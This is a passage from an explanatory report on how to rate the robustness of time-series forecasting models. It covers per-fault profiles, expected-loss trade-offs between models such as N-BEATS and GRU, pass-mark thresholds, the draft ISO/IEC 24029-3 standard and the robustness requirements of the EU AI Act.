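The simplest alternative to one grade is to publish the results for each kind of fault separately. *TS-Fault* recommends this, with clean accuracy reported alongside robustness and the results divided by fault mode and difficulty. Here is part of such a profile, with the median rise in error under each fault:

| Model | Clean error | Time-warped shock | Dependency fracture | Regime change with gaps | Cascading failure |
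|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.680 | 0% | 0% | 26% | 23% |
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 6% | 0% | 15,300% | 465% |
| Nonstationary Transformer | 0.608 | 18% | 3% | 20,000% | 1,900% |
| Moirai | 0.682 | 2% | 0% | 45,800% | 4,900% |

Moirai loses less accuracy than the Nonstationary Transformer under the two milder faults and more under the two severe ones. A buyer whose sensors only produce brief spikes can ignore the last two columns and choose N-BEATS for its accuracy on clean data. A buyer whose sensors drift and spread errors to other series would look at the last column first.

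A profile is much like the EU tyre label, which grades fuel efficiency and wet grip separately and leaves drivers to decide which matters more. With a profile, buyers have to combine the grades themselves, and the user study suggests that many would find this hard. A profile also covers only the faults that someone thought to test. *TS-Fault* applies one fault mode at a time and leaves combinations to future work, so its columns don't show what happens when a regime change and a sensor failure coincide.

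### Expected loss for a known mix of faults

A buyer who can estimate how often faults occur can combine the columns without arbitrary weights, as in the example of the clerk's zeros. With p as the share of windows that contain a fault, and L and A as before for the clean error and the average error under faults, the expected error is

E = (1 − p)L + pA.

If 2 percent of windows contain faults of the kinds and sizes in *TS-Fault*, in equal shares, the expected squared errors are

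N-BEATS: 0.98 × 0.449 + 0.02 × 21.59 = 0.87

GRU: 0.98 × 0.680 + 0.02 × 0.775 = 0.68.

GRU is the better choice. The two models have equal expected errors when p is about 1.1 percent, and N-BEATS is better below that. Because the weights are now frequencies, an operator can check them against maintenance records, but there is no way to check a weight of three quarters on WRS.

The buyer still has to say what an error costs. Squared error treats one miss of 10 units as being as bad as a hundred misses of 1 unit. If the cost grows in proportion to the size of the miss, the mean absolute error is the right measure, and the best of the 21 models changes (own calculation):

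| Best model | If cost follows squared error | If cost follows absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | Never | Faults in under 0.7% of windows |
| N-BEATS | Under 1.1% | 0.7% to 13% |
| GRU | Over 1.1% | Over 13% |

TimesFM has the worst average robustness ratio in the benchmark, yet it is the right choice for a buyer with rare faults and proportional costs. The choice of model also depends on how severe the faults are. If all faults are at the mildest level, N-BEATS and GRU break even on squared error when faults affect 12 percent of windows. If all are at the hardest level, they break even at 0.5 percent (own calculation).

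The rest of the forecasting system can also change the answer, and a rating of the model alone would not account for it. Suppose an automatic check catches every faulty window and substitutes a backup forecast with a squared error of 2. At p = 2 percent, the expected error with N-BEATS falls from 0.87 to 0.48, below GRU's 0.68.

Expected loss is hard to estimate because many operators don't know how often each fault occurs, and the rarest faults can dominate the total. The break-even point is still useful, because an operator who doesn't know the exact share of faulty windows may be sure that it is well above 1 percent. Operators with similar equipment and costs could also share one calculation, and a single ranking makes sense for such a group.

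### Pass marks, standards and law

A pass mark is a limit set before the test, and the result shows only whether a model stayed within it. Like grades, pass marks can give different results to two nearly equal models if they fall on either side of the limit. Unlike ARC's grades, a model's result doesn't depend on which other models took part.

A limit on the loss of accuracy should come with a limit on the error itself. Suppose a buyer of a share price model accepts a rise in error of at most 10 percent when zeros enter the data. In the stock experiment, five of the eleven systems pass: MOMENT, numbers-only Phi-3, Gemini with plots, and the random and biased baselines (own calculation). The two baselines pass because zeros barely affect forecasts that are already useless, and Gemini with plots passes because its error on clean data was unusually high. If the buyer instead requires a MASE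 of at most 6 on both clean data and data with zeros, only Chronos and the vision transformer trained on 2000–2014 data pass, while numbers-only Gemini narrowly fails at 6.13.

ISO/IEC's draft standard 24029-3, on statistical methods for assessing neural network robustness, uses the pass-mark approach. Developers must set a threshold for each robustness property before the assessment and justify it by the task, setting and specific use. The system counts as robust "along that property" if its measured drop in performance is below the threshold. Developers should test each perturbation separately where possible, and also test meaningful combinations. After deployment, they must regularly collect new data and check the system against the same thresholds.

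The ISO/IEC draft does not ask for a single overall grade, but it includes two families of methods that testers should use only to compare models. One estimates the smallest perturbation that changes a network's decision, and the other measures how sharply the network's output surface curves. The draft covers only neural networks, so it would not apply to ARIMA. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, and in June ISO/IEC still listed the standard as under development.

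European law doesn't require a grade either. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the AI Act's text before its July 2026 amendment. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It also allows developers to achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans, like the backup forecast in the example above. The requirement therefore applies to the whole system, and a rating of its forecasting model could not show whether the system complies.

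The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the Portuguese law firm VdA, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, cites delays in preparing the technical standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

The European standard on robustness is at an early stage. The project page for *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for work on a separate part about robustness. In a May 2025 entry, DIN planned to cover accuracy and robustness in one part. Meanwhile, the Spanish AI agency, AESIA, offers non-binding advice in its *Robustness guideline*. The *Article 15* page from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, turns the article into yes-or-no checks.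 One check is whether developers have completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions, which a developer could pass even if the recorded results were poor.

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) criticises the planned European standards for aiming at broad coverage without enough technical detail for particular uses. It proposes layered standards, so that tests and metrics can suit the use case, the data and the model. Under such standards, grid operators and share traders could test their forecasting models against different faults and hold them to different limits.
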